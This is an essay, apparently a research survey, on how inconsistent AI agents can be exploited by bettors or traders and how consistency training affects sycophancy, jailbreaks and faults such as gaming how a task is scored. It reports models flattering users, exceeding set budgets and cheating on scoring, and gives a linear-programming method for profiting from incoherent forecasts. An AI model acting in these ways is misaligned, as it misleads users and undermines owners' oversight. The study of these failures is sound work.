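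Critics objected that a rule of this kind fills the gaps in an agent's preferences in another way. Suppose an agent often chooses between eggs and albums. On Monday it takes an egg and turns down an album with a dollar attached. On Tuesday the options are an album or an egg with a dollar attached. If it takes the album, it will have an egg and an album, but the opposite choices would have given it both plus two dollars. If Thornley's rule also covers options turned down on Monday, it forbids taking Tuesday's album, because the agent has already turned down an album with a dollar. Monday's arbitrary choice then determines Tuesday's, and the agent starts to behave as if it ranked eggs above albums. Researchers call this narrowing "trammelling", and a critical comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* suggests that Petersen's proposal may merely move all of it to the first step.

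The objection has some force, since the further back an agent remembers, the more its choices resemble those of an agent with complete preferences. But the resulting ranking covers only eggs and albums, and it depends on which choice came up first. It doesn't come from a principle that would also determine how the agent should act when facing a predictor or a copy of itself. Trammelling could therefore complete an agent's preferences one comparison at a time without combining its decision habits into one rule.

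### A force of unknown strength

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that even if advanced AI will maximise expected utility, this doesn't predict any particular behaviour, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a creature that lies on the ground twitching is maximising utility if it values that exact series of twitches.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts the logic but not the conclusion usually drawn from it. She argues that the important question is how likely each kind of behaviour is, which depends on what is going on inside the system. She compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. The first couple is happy to sit there, while the second is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but only the second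 couple has a reason to change something, so their car will probably drive off eventually.

Her AI example is an assistant that signs a user up for a gym membership at $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership that offers less than the original $5 one. Some utility function fits these choices. But if the assistant actually wants the user to have both a good membership and more money, and weighs the two differently in each comparison, it has a reason to change how it chooses.

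Grace describes three ways such a force could act. An agent might reform its own preferences, design or selection might favour coherent agents, or coherent agents might outcompete the rest. She doesn't claim that any of these leads all the way to expected-utility maximisation. People still make Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, so the force can't be overwhelming, although she notes that AI systems may be easier to reform than people. AI Impacts notes that an agent might also accept its losses, because each swap that led to them was worth making.

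Grace gives the example of a creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days. The creature treats similar cases differently but is still coherent, so no internal conflict pushes it to change, though its owner may want it to. If the owner won't pay $13 for a red ball and the creature buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two together have wasted money. The vendor from the fair may be like this creature. If so, any pressure to treat predictors and copies alike has to come from someone who wants them treated alike.

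### Stopping the loss and keeping the habits

Even an agent whose preferences conflict can stop the loss without resolving the conflict. The agent with the fruit could acquire any of three devices and keep its cycle of preferences. The table shows how it would fare with each in the three paid swaps and in the scheme in which the fee comes first.

| Device | Three paid swaps | Fee asked first |
|---|---|---|
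| None: judges each offer alone | pays 3 cents, ends with the same apple | gets a quince for free |
| Foresight | pays 1 cent for a quince | pays 1 cent for its own apple |
| Memory: takes nothing worse than what it has turned down | pays 1 cent for a quince | keeps the apple for free |
| Refusal to trade | keeps the apple for free | keeps the apple for free |

Foresight prevents the loss in one scheme but causes it in the other, where the agent would do better to judge each offer on its own. Memory prevents the loss in both, but Thornley designed his rule for agents without cyclic preferences, and it makes an agent with them refuse swaps that it prefers. Refusing all trades is the safest device but also the crudest, because the agent gives up every swap that would have benefited it.

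Gustafsson would object to the last two. He holds that it is irrational to choose against one's own preference at the moment of choice, and that if an agent can escape exploitation only by changing its preferences, the original ones were already defective. But a developer can't use either point to predict what a system will do. A developer could protect the system's money with a trading limit, a log of past offers or an instruction to stick to a plan, without changing the habits that made it vulnerable.

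## Whether other agents would exploit the inconsistency, and whether that would change the system

A developer needs such protection only if somebody actually makes the costly offers. Suppose the fairground model takes goods back for $10 when a customer asks for a refund, but sells the same goods for $9 when a customer asks about clearance stock. A trader could buy at $9 and return at $10 all day. Before this changes how the model decides, four things have to happen:

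1. Someone finds the inconsistency.
2. The gain exceeds the cost of trading on it.
3. The owner or developer notices the loss.
4. The loss feeds back into the model's training, the choice of model, or its instructions.

If any of these fails, there is no pressure on the model's habits. The trader may never try both phrases, or may find that a dollar a time isn't worth the time spent queueing. The owner may blame the loss on a slow day, or may notice it and close the refund counter rather than change the model.

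### What a bettor could take from a model's forecasts

Inconsistencies are easiest to find when the model states probabilities. Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that probabilities for a finite set of events are coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against them. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) bases a measurement on this theorem.

Each model received a stock's last 60 daily returns and was asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in a given range. Returns were measured in standard deviations, and boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 split them into four ranges. These combine into 14 events, such as "below −1" and "between −1 and 1", excluding the impossible event and the certain one. In the main test, each question went to a fresh session, as if from a different user. The study covered 15 models and 100 combinations of stock and date, and collected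 365,100 answers including its variations.

Let pᵢ be the stated probability of event i and bᵢ the bettor's stake on it, which is negative for a bet against. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j, and 0 if it doesn't. The arbitrage profit is then

ℓ(p) = max over stakes with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1 of [ min over outcomes j of Σ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ].

The minimum is the bettor's worst outcome for a given set of stakes, and the maximum is the best that this worst outcome can be across all choices of stakes. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, solves the problem exactly. The bettor needs the 14 answers and this method, but doesn't need to know why the model gave those answers.

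One particularly incoherent set of answers put the probability of a return between −1 and 0 at 0.4000, between 0 and 1 at 0.3833, and between −1 and 1 at 0.8167. The first two should add up to the third, but they come to 0.7833. A bettor therefore buys the two narrow events and sells the wide one.

| Bet of one unit | Return from −1 to 0 | Return from 0 to 1 | Any other return |
|---|---|---|---|
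| Buy "−1 to 0" at 0.4000 | +0.6000 | −0.4000 | −0.4000 |
| Buy "0 to 1" at 0.3833 | −0.3833 | +0.6167 | −0.3833 |
| Sell "−1 to 1" at 0.8167 | −0.1833 | −0.1833 | +0.8167 |
| Total | +0.0334 | +0.0334 | +0.0334 |

The bettor has staked three units, so the guaranteed profit per unit is 0.0334/3, or 0.01113. The smallest repair that makes the three probabilities agree also changes each by 0.01113, raising the first two and lowering the third. In general, the arbitrage profit per unit equals the largest change to any one probability needed to reach the nearest coherent set.

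On the 14 basic questions, the mean profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002067 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.1994 for Mistral Small 3.2. A bettor staking $1,000 would make a guaranteed profit averaging about $2 against the first model and $199 against the second. Rounding explains almost none of this, since rounding answers to four decimal places can create a profit of at most 0.00005 per unit.

Cyclic preferences are harder to exploit through trade. The largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested had cycles in under 1% of triples, but a list of 500 outcomes contains 20.7 million triples, so there could still be as many as 200,000 cycles. Most would be useless to a dealer because they involve outcomes the dealer can't supply, such as a 10% fall in global poverty.

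### What trading costs leave

Suppose betting costs 0.5% of the amount staked. The bettor's net profit per unit staked is then ℓ − 0.005, whatever the size of the stake, so betting is profitable only if ℓ is above 0.005. At the mean figures, a $1,000 bet against GPT-OSS-120B would lose about $3, and the same bet against Mistral Small 3.2 would make about $194.

GPT-OSS-120B is somewhat less safe than its average profit implies, because a bettor can collect the quotes first and bet only when the profit is large enough. The profit was at least 0.5% on 15 of the 100 stock-days and at least 1% on six. A bettor may also be able to make the model less coherent. Andrews and Sarkar added short notes from the person asking, such as "my gut says the probability is around 70%", and found that irrelevant details could increase the arbitrage profit by an order of magnitude. A tenfold increase would raise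 GPT-OSS-120B's average to about 2%, well above the trading cost. Questions that linked two stocks or several days also raised the profit.

The model's randomness would not hinder a bettor either. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five passes 95% of the time, so its contradictions mostly stayed the same from pass to pass, and a bettor could look for them again.

Nobody lost money in this study, because the forecasts weren't tradable and stating a probability of 0.8167 isn't an offer to bet at those odds. The figures show how large the opportunity would be if a developer let a model quote prices to anyone, which few would do without some checks.

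More coherent models also made more accurate forecasts, with a rank correlation of 0.91 across the 15 models. An owner who picks a model for its accuracy will therefore tend to get a coherent one, even if no one exploits the incoherent ones. But the models' Brier scores, which measure the mean squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, ranged only from 0.1966 to 0.2157. The Brier score distinguished 32 of the 105 pairs of models with statistical confidence, while arbitrage profit distinguished 101. An owner who looks only at accuracy could easily miss a large difference in how much two models would lose to a bettor.

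### Bad bargains and inconsistent ones

AI agents are more likely to meet each other as buyer and seller than as bettor and bookmaker. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models negotiate over real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. The seller knew an estimated wholesale cost, and the buyer had a budget. Weaker models selling to DeepSeek-R1 received 7% to 14% less than DeepSeek-R1 did when it negotiated with itself, and weaker models buying from it paid 1% to 2% more.

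These losses don't show that anyone exploited an inconsistency. A shopkeeper who prices everything 10% too low may have coherent preferences and still lose money on every sale. A loss counts as exploitation of inconsistency only if it results from the agent treating the same deal differently after a change that shouldn't matter to the agent, and the other party causes that change or takes advantage of it.

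One result in the study does fit that description. Buyers had instructions to get the lowest possible price, so a budget above the retail price gave them no reason to pay more. Yet four of the nine models sometimes paid more than the retail price when their budget was 20% above it. In the transcripts Zhu and colleagues examined, this often happened after the seller asked about the budget and the buyer revealed it. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 never overpaid this way, so more capable models may lose this habit without anyone punishing it.

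Other habits lasted longer, including anchoring, the tendency of the first number mentioned to pull the final result towards it. In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) had models bargain with copies of themselves and expressed each opening offer and final price as a position between the seller's and buyer's private valuations. The rank correlation between the two positions was 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

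Those correlations probably overstate the effect of the opening offer. If every negotiation opened at 50 and closed at 45, the two positions would still rise and fall together, because both depend on the same two valuations. Opening offers did cluster heavily at 50. But prices that hardly respond to what the item is worth to either side are also a predictable weakness. The six models in the study didn't converge on a common way of bargaining, so greater general ability had not yet pushed them towards one strategy.

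An agent that knows what the other side wants may still fail to profit from it. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), two agents negotiated ten terms of a car sale, and sometimes one of them received a ranked list of the other's priorities. The main experiments used Qwen3-235B. Informed agents described the other side's priorities accurately in their written reasoning, often early on. The table shows average results on a scale where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is the agent's ideal deal.

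| Who has the other side's priorities | Buyer | Seller | Talks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller was informed, the buyer gained 0.069 and the seller lost 0.044. The seller's loss is less than twice its standard error, so it may be chance, but there is no sign that the information helped the seller. Sellers tended to use what they knew to give buyers what they wanted, without asking for enough in return. Cosentino and colleagues then made both agents state, before each offer, what they would give and ask for, but this didn't make the final deals more efficient.

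An agent like these might discover a rival's inconsistency and fail to profit from it. That offers only limited protection, because a bettor can use a linear program to work out the bets, and a seller in the earlier study only had to ask about the budget. In the near term, exploitation therefore seems more likely to come from simple, repeatable tricks than from clever bargaining.

### Whether the loser notices

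Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) provides some field evidence. In December 2025, 69 employees let Claude models buy and sell their belongings for them in four parallel runs, only one of which had its deals carried out. In that run, all the agents were Claude Opus 4.5, and they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two of the other three runs, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

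Across the four runs, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item, and paid $2.45 less when buying. These differences are large, given that the median price was $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku got $38 for it from the same buyer.

The participants hardly noticed. Before learning which run was real, they rated deals by Opus at 4.05 and deals by Haiku at 4.06, on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

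The gap between Opus and Haiku is a difference in skill, so the experiment doesn't measure how often agents exploit inconsistency, but it is some evidence about whether people notice losses. If participants can't detect a price difference of around 20% of the median, they are unlikely to detect a model whose contradictions cost them 0.2%. They also had no second deal for comparison until the researchers showed them one. A business that reviews thousands of transactions would notice losses more easily, particularly from a loop like the refund trick, where the same customer's name appears on every transaction.

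Even an owner who notices the problem may struggle to fix it with instructions. Some participants asked for hard bargaining, but this had no statistically significant effect on what they got once Anthropic accounted for their higher asking prices. A precise rule such as "never refund more than the sale price" might work better than a request about style, but the choice of model mattered more for general bargaining performance.

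### When competition protects the inconsistent

Exploiters may also compete with each other, which can eliminate the loss before anyone has to notice it. Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, distinguishes two arguments that economists make from Dutch books, and competition undermines both. The first is that traders with inconsistent preferences go bankrupt and so stop mattering to the economy. The second is that such ruinous trades are rare in practice, so the preferences that would lead to them must be rare too.

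His example is a consumer who has 3 units of consumption for today, 2 for tomorrow and 1 for the day after. She always gives the present day full weight and each later day half weight, so her value today is

ln c₁ + ½(ln c₂ + ln c₃).

Today she wants equal amounts on the two later days, and she wrongly expects to feel the same tomorrow. But when tomorrow comes, it is the present day, so she wants twice as much that day as on the day after.

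| | One arbitrageur | Competing arbitrageurs |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After today's trade | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After tomorrow's trade | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Total loss | 0.33 | 0 |

Suppose an agent has inconsistent preferences about what she receives on three days. A lone arbitrageur can offer trades that she only just accepts and leave her with less on all three days. If arbitrageurs compete, they have to offer better terms until they make no profit. She still reverses herself, but she ends up with what she started with. Her preferences remain inconsistent, and she has no loss to learn from.

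In *Safety in Markets*, Laibson and Yariv (2007) prove that no consumer in a competitive market makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what she started with, provided her preferences are time-separable, meaning that the value of one day's consumption doesn't depend on another day's. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* replaces time-separability with a different condition on how tastes change, and notes that without some such condition a consumer is in general open to a money pump. Yariv and Laibson (2004), who give an earlier version of the theorem in a paper also titled *Safety in Markets*, add that when trading is costly, Dutch books are plausible only if people misjudge their own future behaviour.

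Inconsistency can still harm an agent when nobody profits from it. If Laibson's consumer starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units for three days, competitive trading takes her to 3, 2 and 1. She still has 6 units in total, so an audit would show no loss, but by her own standards on each day, she is worse off than if she hadn't traded.

Firms can also exploit their customers while competing with each other. In *Deception and Consumer Protection in Competitive Markets*, Heidhues, Köszegi and Murooka model loans with two repayment plans. A borrower who is even slightly too optimistic about her self-control expects to choose the cheap, fast plan but later chooses the expensive, slow one. Competition returns the profits to borrowers as a group through better initial terms, but each still borrows more than she would if she knew how she would repay.

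### Which of these conditions hold for AI agents

Laibson illustrates the role of posted prices with apples. A man who believes that eating an apple will save his life still pays the market price, because the shop charges everyone the same. If he believes that only one particular farm's apples will save him, and the farmer knows it, the farmer can charge him much more. An AI agent that buys from public price lists is in the first situation, while one that negotiates each deal in private, as in the experiments above, is closer to the second.

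The other conditions look doubtful too. An agent whose valuation depends on the first price it sees doesn't have time-separable preferences. A model that answers in separate sessions, with no record of its other answers, is also likely to predict its later choices poorly, and costly trading doesn't rule out Dutch books in that situation. Long contracts could help in principle. *Long-Term Contracting with Time-Inconsistent Agents* (Gottlieb and Zhang, 2021) shows that the loss from overweighting the present vanishes as contracts get longer, but only if firms can offer exclusive contracts and know how strong the bias is. An agent that deals with many strangers, one purchase at a time, gets little of this protection.

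Exploitation could therefore persist among AI agents, but it may not eliminate the agents that lose from it. In *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), Lawrence Blume and David Easley studied which traders a market eliminates. When traders are equally patient and can bet on every possible event, wealth gradually moves to those with the most accurate beliefs. When some bets are unavailable, this may not happen.

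Coherent beliefs can still be inaccurate, and a bettor who holds them can lose ground to a more accurate one. Say Anna and Ben bet repeatedly on a fair coin, each dividing all their money between heads and tails in proportion to their beliefs. Anna gives heads a probability of 50%, and Ben gives it 60%. Ben is coherent, since his two probabilities add up to 1, but his estimate is wrong. Each heads multiplies his wealth relative to Anna's by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and each tails multiplies it by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. After 50 heads and 50 tails, his wealth relative to hers has fallen to 0.96⁵⁰, or about 13%, of its starting value.

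An AI agent also trades with its owner's money. Losses reduce its share of the market only if the owner stops funding it or switches to another model, so the bankruptcy argument depends on what the owner notices and decides.

Agents who profit from the inconsistency have little reason to tell the system's owner about it. Laibson calls this the curse of education. Suppose a bank account costs $100 a year to run, half the customers pay $60 in hidden fees, and the other half know about the fees and avoid them with $10 worth of effort. Competition drives the price of an account down to $70, where the bank breaks even. A rival with no hidden fees has to charge $100. If the rival explains the fees to a customer who has been paying $130 in total, she can stay at her current bank, avoid the fees, and pay the equivalent of $80, so the rival gains nothing by telling her. The customer has learned to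 avoid one fee, but her other spending habits stay the same.

### What a developer would probably do

A developer who does find out can respond in much the same way as that customer. Andrews and Sarkar found that asking GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events in one prompt, instead of one at a time, reduced the arbitrage profit almost to the level that rounding alone would produce. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) report that language models generally break the rules of probability when they update their beliefs, but do far better with written reasoning and the ability to run code. A developer could also run the linear program on the model's answers and publish the nearest coherent probabilities, which would eliminate the arbitrage profit on those events without changing the model.

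| Response | What it changes | Would it merge habits? |
|---|---|---|
| Patch: related questions in one prompt, or corrected outputs | the prompt or the published answers | no |
| Spending limit | the largest possible loss | no |
| Refusal to make the affected kind of trade | the range of deals on offer | no |
| Replacement with another model | which model does the work | only if the new model already follows one rule |
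| Retraining on the losses | the weights | possibly, if the losses are varied enough |

A spending limit works best when it is enforced outside the model, by a payment system that declines any transaction over the limit. Models sometimes exceed a budget they have been given. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B accepted deals above its stated budget in about 12% of cases, and even DeepSeek-R1 did so in 1.7%.

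When an AI agent is exploited, the most important response may be for its owner to replace the model, because an owner can switch models in an afternoon, whereas a firm can't easily replace a person's preferences. Over time, these replacements could leave more coherent models in use. But a more coherent model has to be available, and the owner would choose it for its coherence in the trades that lost money, not for how it makes decisions involving predictors or copies of itself.

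Retraining is the only response in the table that changes the weights, and its result depends on what the exploiters found. If all the losses came from the refund trick, the model would most easily learn to use one price for refunds and clearance stock. As with the owner of the two stalls, a general rule becomes the easier fix only if new conflicts keep appearing, and the developer would also have to train on them instead of blocking each one.

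## Training a model to be consistent on purpose

Developers can train a model to be consistent before anyone exploits its contradictions. This consistency training changes the model's weights directly. Researchers have used it mostly to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to believe. For example, a sycophantic model says that 2 + 2 is 4 when asked plainly, but 5 when the user mentions a preference for 5.

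### Copying the answer to the plain question

James Chua and colleagues introduced bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), in which a model's answer to the plain question becomes the target for the loaded one. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, apply it as follows:

1. Take a clean prompt, such as a multiple-choice question about 2 + 2, and make a wrapped copy that adds an irrelevant cue, such as the user's liking for a wrong option.
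2. Have the model answer the clean prompt, and store the answer y.
3. Train the model to give y in response to the wrapped prompt, by minimising −Σ log p(yₜ | earlier words of y, wrapped prompt).

People don't have to write the training answers, but the answers should come from the current version of the model being trained. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo, its accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. It scored 89.1% when trained on its own answers.

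Activation consistency training (ACT) matches the model's internal states instead of its words. At each layer, a network represents each token of the prompt as a long list of numbers. If h is that list at token t and layer l, θ the current weights and θ₀ the weights before training, the loss is

average over t and l of ‖ h(θ, t, l, wrapped) − h(θ₀, t, l, clean) ‖².

If a state were a list of two numbers, (1.3, 0.1) on the wrapped prompt and (1.0, 0.5) on the clean one, the squared distance would be 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. The clean states stay fixed, so training can only move the wrapped ones. The average covers only the final tokens that both prompts share, because training on all positions made the model's behaviour unstable.

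Irpan and colleagues first checked whether matching states could work. They copied the clean states into Gemma 2 2B as it processed the wrapped prompt, and the share of questions on which it avoided the user's wrong answer rose from 49% to 86%. ACT trains the network to produce those states by itself. For the full experiment, they tested on MMLU questions with a wrong suggestion added and took the training questions from three other datasets.

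| Avoids the user's wrong answer | Untrained | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

The two methods reach similar scores in different ways. In Gemma 3 4B, BCT made the answers to clean and wrapped prompts more similar, even though the model's internal states on those prompts became less similar. Matching answers therefore don't show that a model has begun to process two prompts in the same way. A model could stop contradicting itself by learning one more habit.

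A trained response can also spread to requests where it isn't wanted. BCT cut the success rate of one set of jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request) against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. But on a set of harmless requests that look harmful, the share the model answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1%.

### Correcting the model's own attempts

In BCT the model studies good answers but never gets feedback on the bad ones it would actually have written. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, change this. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, reads the clean prompt. The model in training, the student, reads the wrapped prompt and writes its own answer. For each token yₜ of that answer, the method computes

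δₜ = log p_student(yₜ | earlier tokens, wrapped) − log p_teacher(yₜ | earlier tokens, clean).

Suppose the user's hint leads the student to choose option A with probability 0.6, while the teacher gives A a probability of 0.1. Then δ is ln 6, or about 1.8, and training makes A less likely. The average of δ over the student's own answers reaches its minimum of zero only when the student and teacher give every continuation the same probability.

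Han and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-20b and a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model on 14,222 pairs of prompts. On 6,000 new pairs, the models chose the wrong answer the user had hinted at 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after BCT and 8.1% after the on-policy method. Some of those answers are mistakes the models would have made without the hint. After subtracting these, the researchers found that the on-policy method removed 76–85% of the hint's effect, depending on the model, and BCT removed 36–72%. BCT also lowered gpt-oss-20b's scores on three tests of general ability by 15 to 35 percentage points, while the on-policy method kept them within about 7 points of the original.

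The test questions had the same format as the training questions, so these numbers provide little evidence about unfamiliar kinds of hints. Han and colleagues also claim an advantage against jailbreaks, but the BCT jailbreak figures in their abstract differ from those in their results.

### Matching other parts of the network, and what carries over

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tests training targets in other parts of the network. One variant matches activity inside the feed-forward blocks, which transform each token separately, using the cosine of the angle between the clean and wrapped states. The other matches attention weights, which determine how much the network draws on each earlier token, using a distance between probability distributions. Response to hints was scaled so that a model without consistency training scores 1. On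 one set of held-out questions, the attention variant lowered the average for five open models to 0.019, and the feed-forward variant lowered it to 0.19. On MMLU questions with hints, ACT did best, at 0.03.

Another experiment tested whether training against one failure helps with others. Lower is better for every number in the table. Frustration is a judge's rating, from 0 to 10, of how much the model's answers resemble distress after a user has rejected its work many times.

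| Gemma 3 27B after | Sycophancy | Jailbreak success | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 |
| feed-forward variant on sycophancy | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 |
| BCT on jailbreaks | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| BCT on frustration | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 |

Training on jailbreaks more than halved sycophancy but did not reduce jailbreaks on this test. Training on frustration left sycophancy almost unchanged and made jailbreaks far more successful. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to stay calm and keep engaging, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request. These results come from a single model, but they look more like broad habits spreading to new situations than a general disposition to treat like cases alike. If the model had such a disposition, training on one failure shouldn't have made another so much worse.

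### Scoring how answers fit together

All the methods so far need a clean prompt with an answer worth copying. Sometimes neither prompt qualifies. One user asks a model to confirm that the flavouring MSG is safe, another asks it to confirm that MSG is harmful, and both get a yes. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should score such answers jointly. They write the score as

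φ = 0 if (R → S) holds, and −1 if it doesn't,

where R is a relation between the inputs and S the relation that the outputs should then have. Here R is that the two claims contradict each other, and S is that the model doesn't affirm both. If R is false, φ is 0 whatever the model answers. Training then maximises L + λ·E[φ], where L is an ordinary objective, such as imitating good answers, and λ sets how much agreement counts.

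Pres and colleagues argue that this does more than move the difficulty from writing good answers to choosing good relations, because judging whether two answers conflict is easier than producing the right one, and a language model can do the judging. They also acknowledge that a model can score perfectly by being too cautious to say anything definite, so they keep L in the objective.

A bettor's guaranteed profit against a model's stated probabilities can serve as a score of this kind. Dragonevskiy describes a proposal by Andrews, *Revealed Rationality* (2026), to use such quantities as training penalties that need no labelled answers. The proposal includes no training experiments, but Dragonevskiy ran some on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Control runs trained the model only to answer factual yes/no questions. The other runs added a penalty equal to the bettor's guaranteed profit from bets on a statement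 and its negation, or on the same statement in two formats. If the model gives a statement probability p and its negation probability q, the profit per unit staked is |p + q − 1|/2, or 0.1 at probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5.

On new statements, the typical profit from negations was 0.331 in the control group and 0.003 with the penalty. Profit from switching formats fell from 0.094 to 0.043. In a later experiment on Phi-3.5, Dragonevskiy tested a phrase for "not" that had never appeared in training. The profit was 0.005, against 0.126 in the control group. The effect therefore mostly carried over to the new phrase, though it was weaker than on the trained one.

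### Coherent and uninformative, or coherent and wrong

In two of the four runs with the penalty, the model became coherent, but its accuracy on questions that required chaining two comparisons fell to chance. Dragonevskiy found two forms of collapse, neither of which left inconsistencies for a bettor to exploit. Probabilities either all settled at 0.5 or became extreme and agreed with one another but had nothing to do with the truth.

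| Probabilities for a true statement and its negation | Guaranteed profit |
|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50: uninformative | 0 |
| 0.01 and 0.99: certain and wrong | 0 |
| 0.85 and 0.20: informative, slightly incoherent | 0.025 |

Dragonevskiy then added a calibration term, (p − t)², where t is 1 for a statement known to be true and 0 for one known to be false. Eight of ten new runs met his standard for stability, and one of the other two missed it narrowly. Factual accuracy was 84.8%, slightly above the control group's 83.2%, and the profit from negations stayed near zero. He had also begun keeping the best checkpoint from each run, which may explain part of the improvement. The calibration term alone didn't reduce the profit from switching formats, so the betting penalty made the formats agree.

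With the same settings at 7 billion parameters, one run in four collapsed, with a factual accuracy of 51%. None of the four later runs with adjusted settings collapsed, but each setting was tried only twice.

Near-zero incoherence can also hide false confidence in a model that wasn't deliberately trained to be consistent. Qwen2.5-7B, as released, had a median guaranteed profit of 0.0001 on Dragonevskiy's main test, but it put nearly all its probabilities close to 0 or 1. SmolLM3-3B was much less certain about invented facts than about real ones. A developer who measured only coherence would prefer the Qwen model, and might be rewarding it for rarely expressing doubt.

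### Consistency training can strengthen a fault

BCT and ACT rely on the model behaving well on the clean prompt. In their jailbreak experiments, Irpan and colleagues kept only the prompts on which it did. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested what happens when the model already has a fault. They gave open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters one of four faults, then applied seven consistency methods. To produce sycophancy, they trained models on arithmetic problems where the user's proposed answer was always right and the model confirmed it. The models then confirmed wrong answers too, such as a user's claim that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8 (it is 6).

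The table shows the share of runs in which ACT and BCT reduced each fault's rate, and the average change in that rate in percentage points.

| Fault | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming the way a task is scored | 100% (−55.2) | 95% (−48.5) |
| Broad misconduct after narrow training on bad advice | 95% (−17.2) | 95% (−17.5) |
| Reliance on a misleading cue in reviews | 30% (+9.5) | 70% (−13.2) |
| Sycophancy | 10% (+18.8) | 35% (+10.0) |

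The result for BCT and sycophancy could be chance, but the other methods showed the same trend. Only a quarter of all the runs on sycophantic models reduced sycophancy. This doesn't contradict the findings of Irpan and colleagues, whose models usually gave a good answer when the prompt contained no hint. Africa and Mani's models were already sycophantic, so the answers they copied often had the same fault. The starting model also mattered within their study, where consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base versions of Llama 3.1 but left it almost unchanged in the versions already trained to follow instructions.

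Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training removes behaviour that varies from prompt to prompt and reinforces behaviour that stays the same. Sycophantic answers followed one template of praise and agreement, while cheating answers varied widely and differed about ten times as much between a small and a large model as sycophantic answers did. But part of the benefit may not come from consistency. Training models on one of their own answers to each prompt, without comparing answers, also reduced cheating in 70% of runs. This training didn't increase sycophancy, which suggests that selecting or revising answers is what entrenches it.

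If this explanation is right, whether a habit survives depends on how stable it is when the prompt changes, and bad habits can be very stable.

### Whether every inconsistency should go

Stenseke and colleagues argued at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 that some moral inconsistency is justified. Removing an inconsistency could do damage. Suppose a model gives careless advice about confidentiality in nine kinds of case and good advice in a tenth, and nobody has yet worked out which principle covers them all. The inconsistency is the only sign that something is wrong, and training the model to be consistent would probably remove both that sign and the one good answer.

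Pres and colleagues have a partial reply. They don't claim that models should be perfectly consistent, and their score constrains a pair of inputs only if the designer has declared them related. They accept that enforced consistency may make a model too rigid where context matters, and say it is an open question when that happens. The reply works well for hints and rewordings, since almost everyone agrees that a user's liking for option A has no bearing on arithmetic. It works less well when people disagree about whether two cases are alike, as they do with Newcomb-type problems, because the designer then has to settle the dispute before training begins.

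### An experiment on decision rules

None of these studies trained a model to choose consistently across Newcomb-type problems. A researcher could do so with the ten-story test, which has versions at match rates of 95% and 60%, by training on six of the stories and keeping four for testing. The model would have to make the same choice whenever two stories have the same match rate, with one-boxing counted as cooperation. Four patterns of behaviour would earn a perfect score, because the model could either cooperate or not at each match rate.

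| At 95% | At 60% | Theory that recommends it |
|---|---|---|
| cooperate | defect | EDT, and FDT if the matches come from a shared procedure or a prediction of it |
| defect | defect | CDT |
| cooperate | cooperate | none of the three |
| defect | cooperate | none of the three |

The objective doesn't favour any row, so the model's starting habits decide. At a given match rate, let pᵢ be the probability that the model cooperates in story i. Stories i and j get the same choice with probability

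pᵢpⱼ + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − pⱼ),

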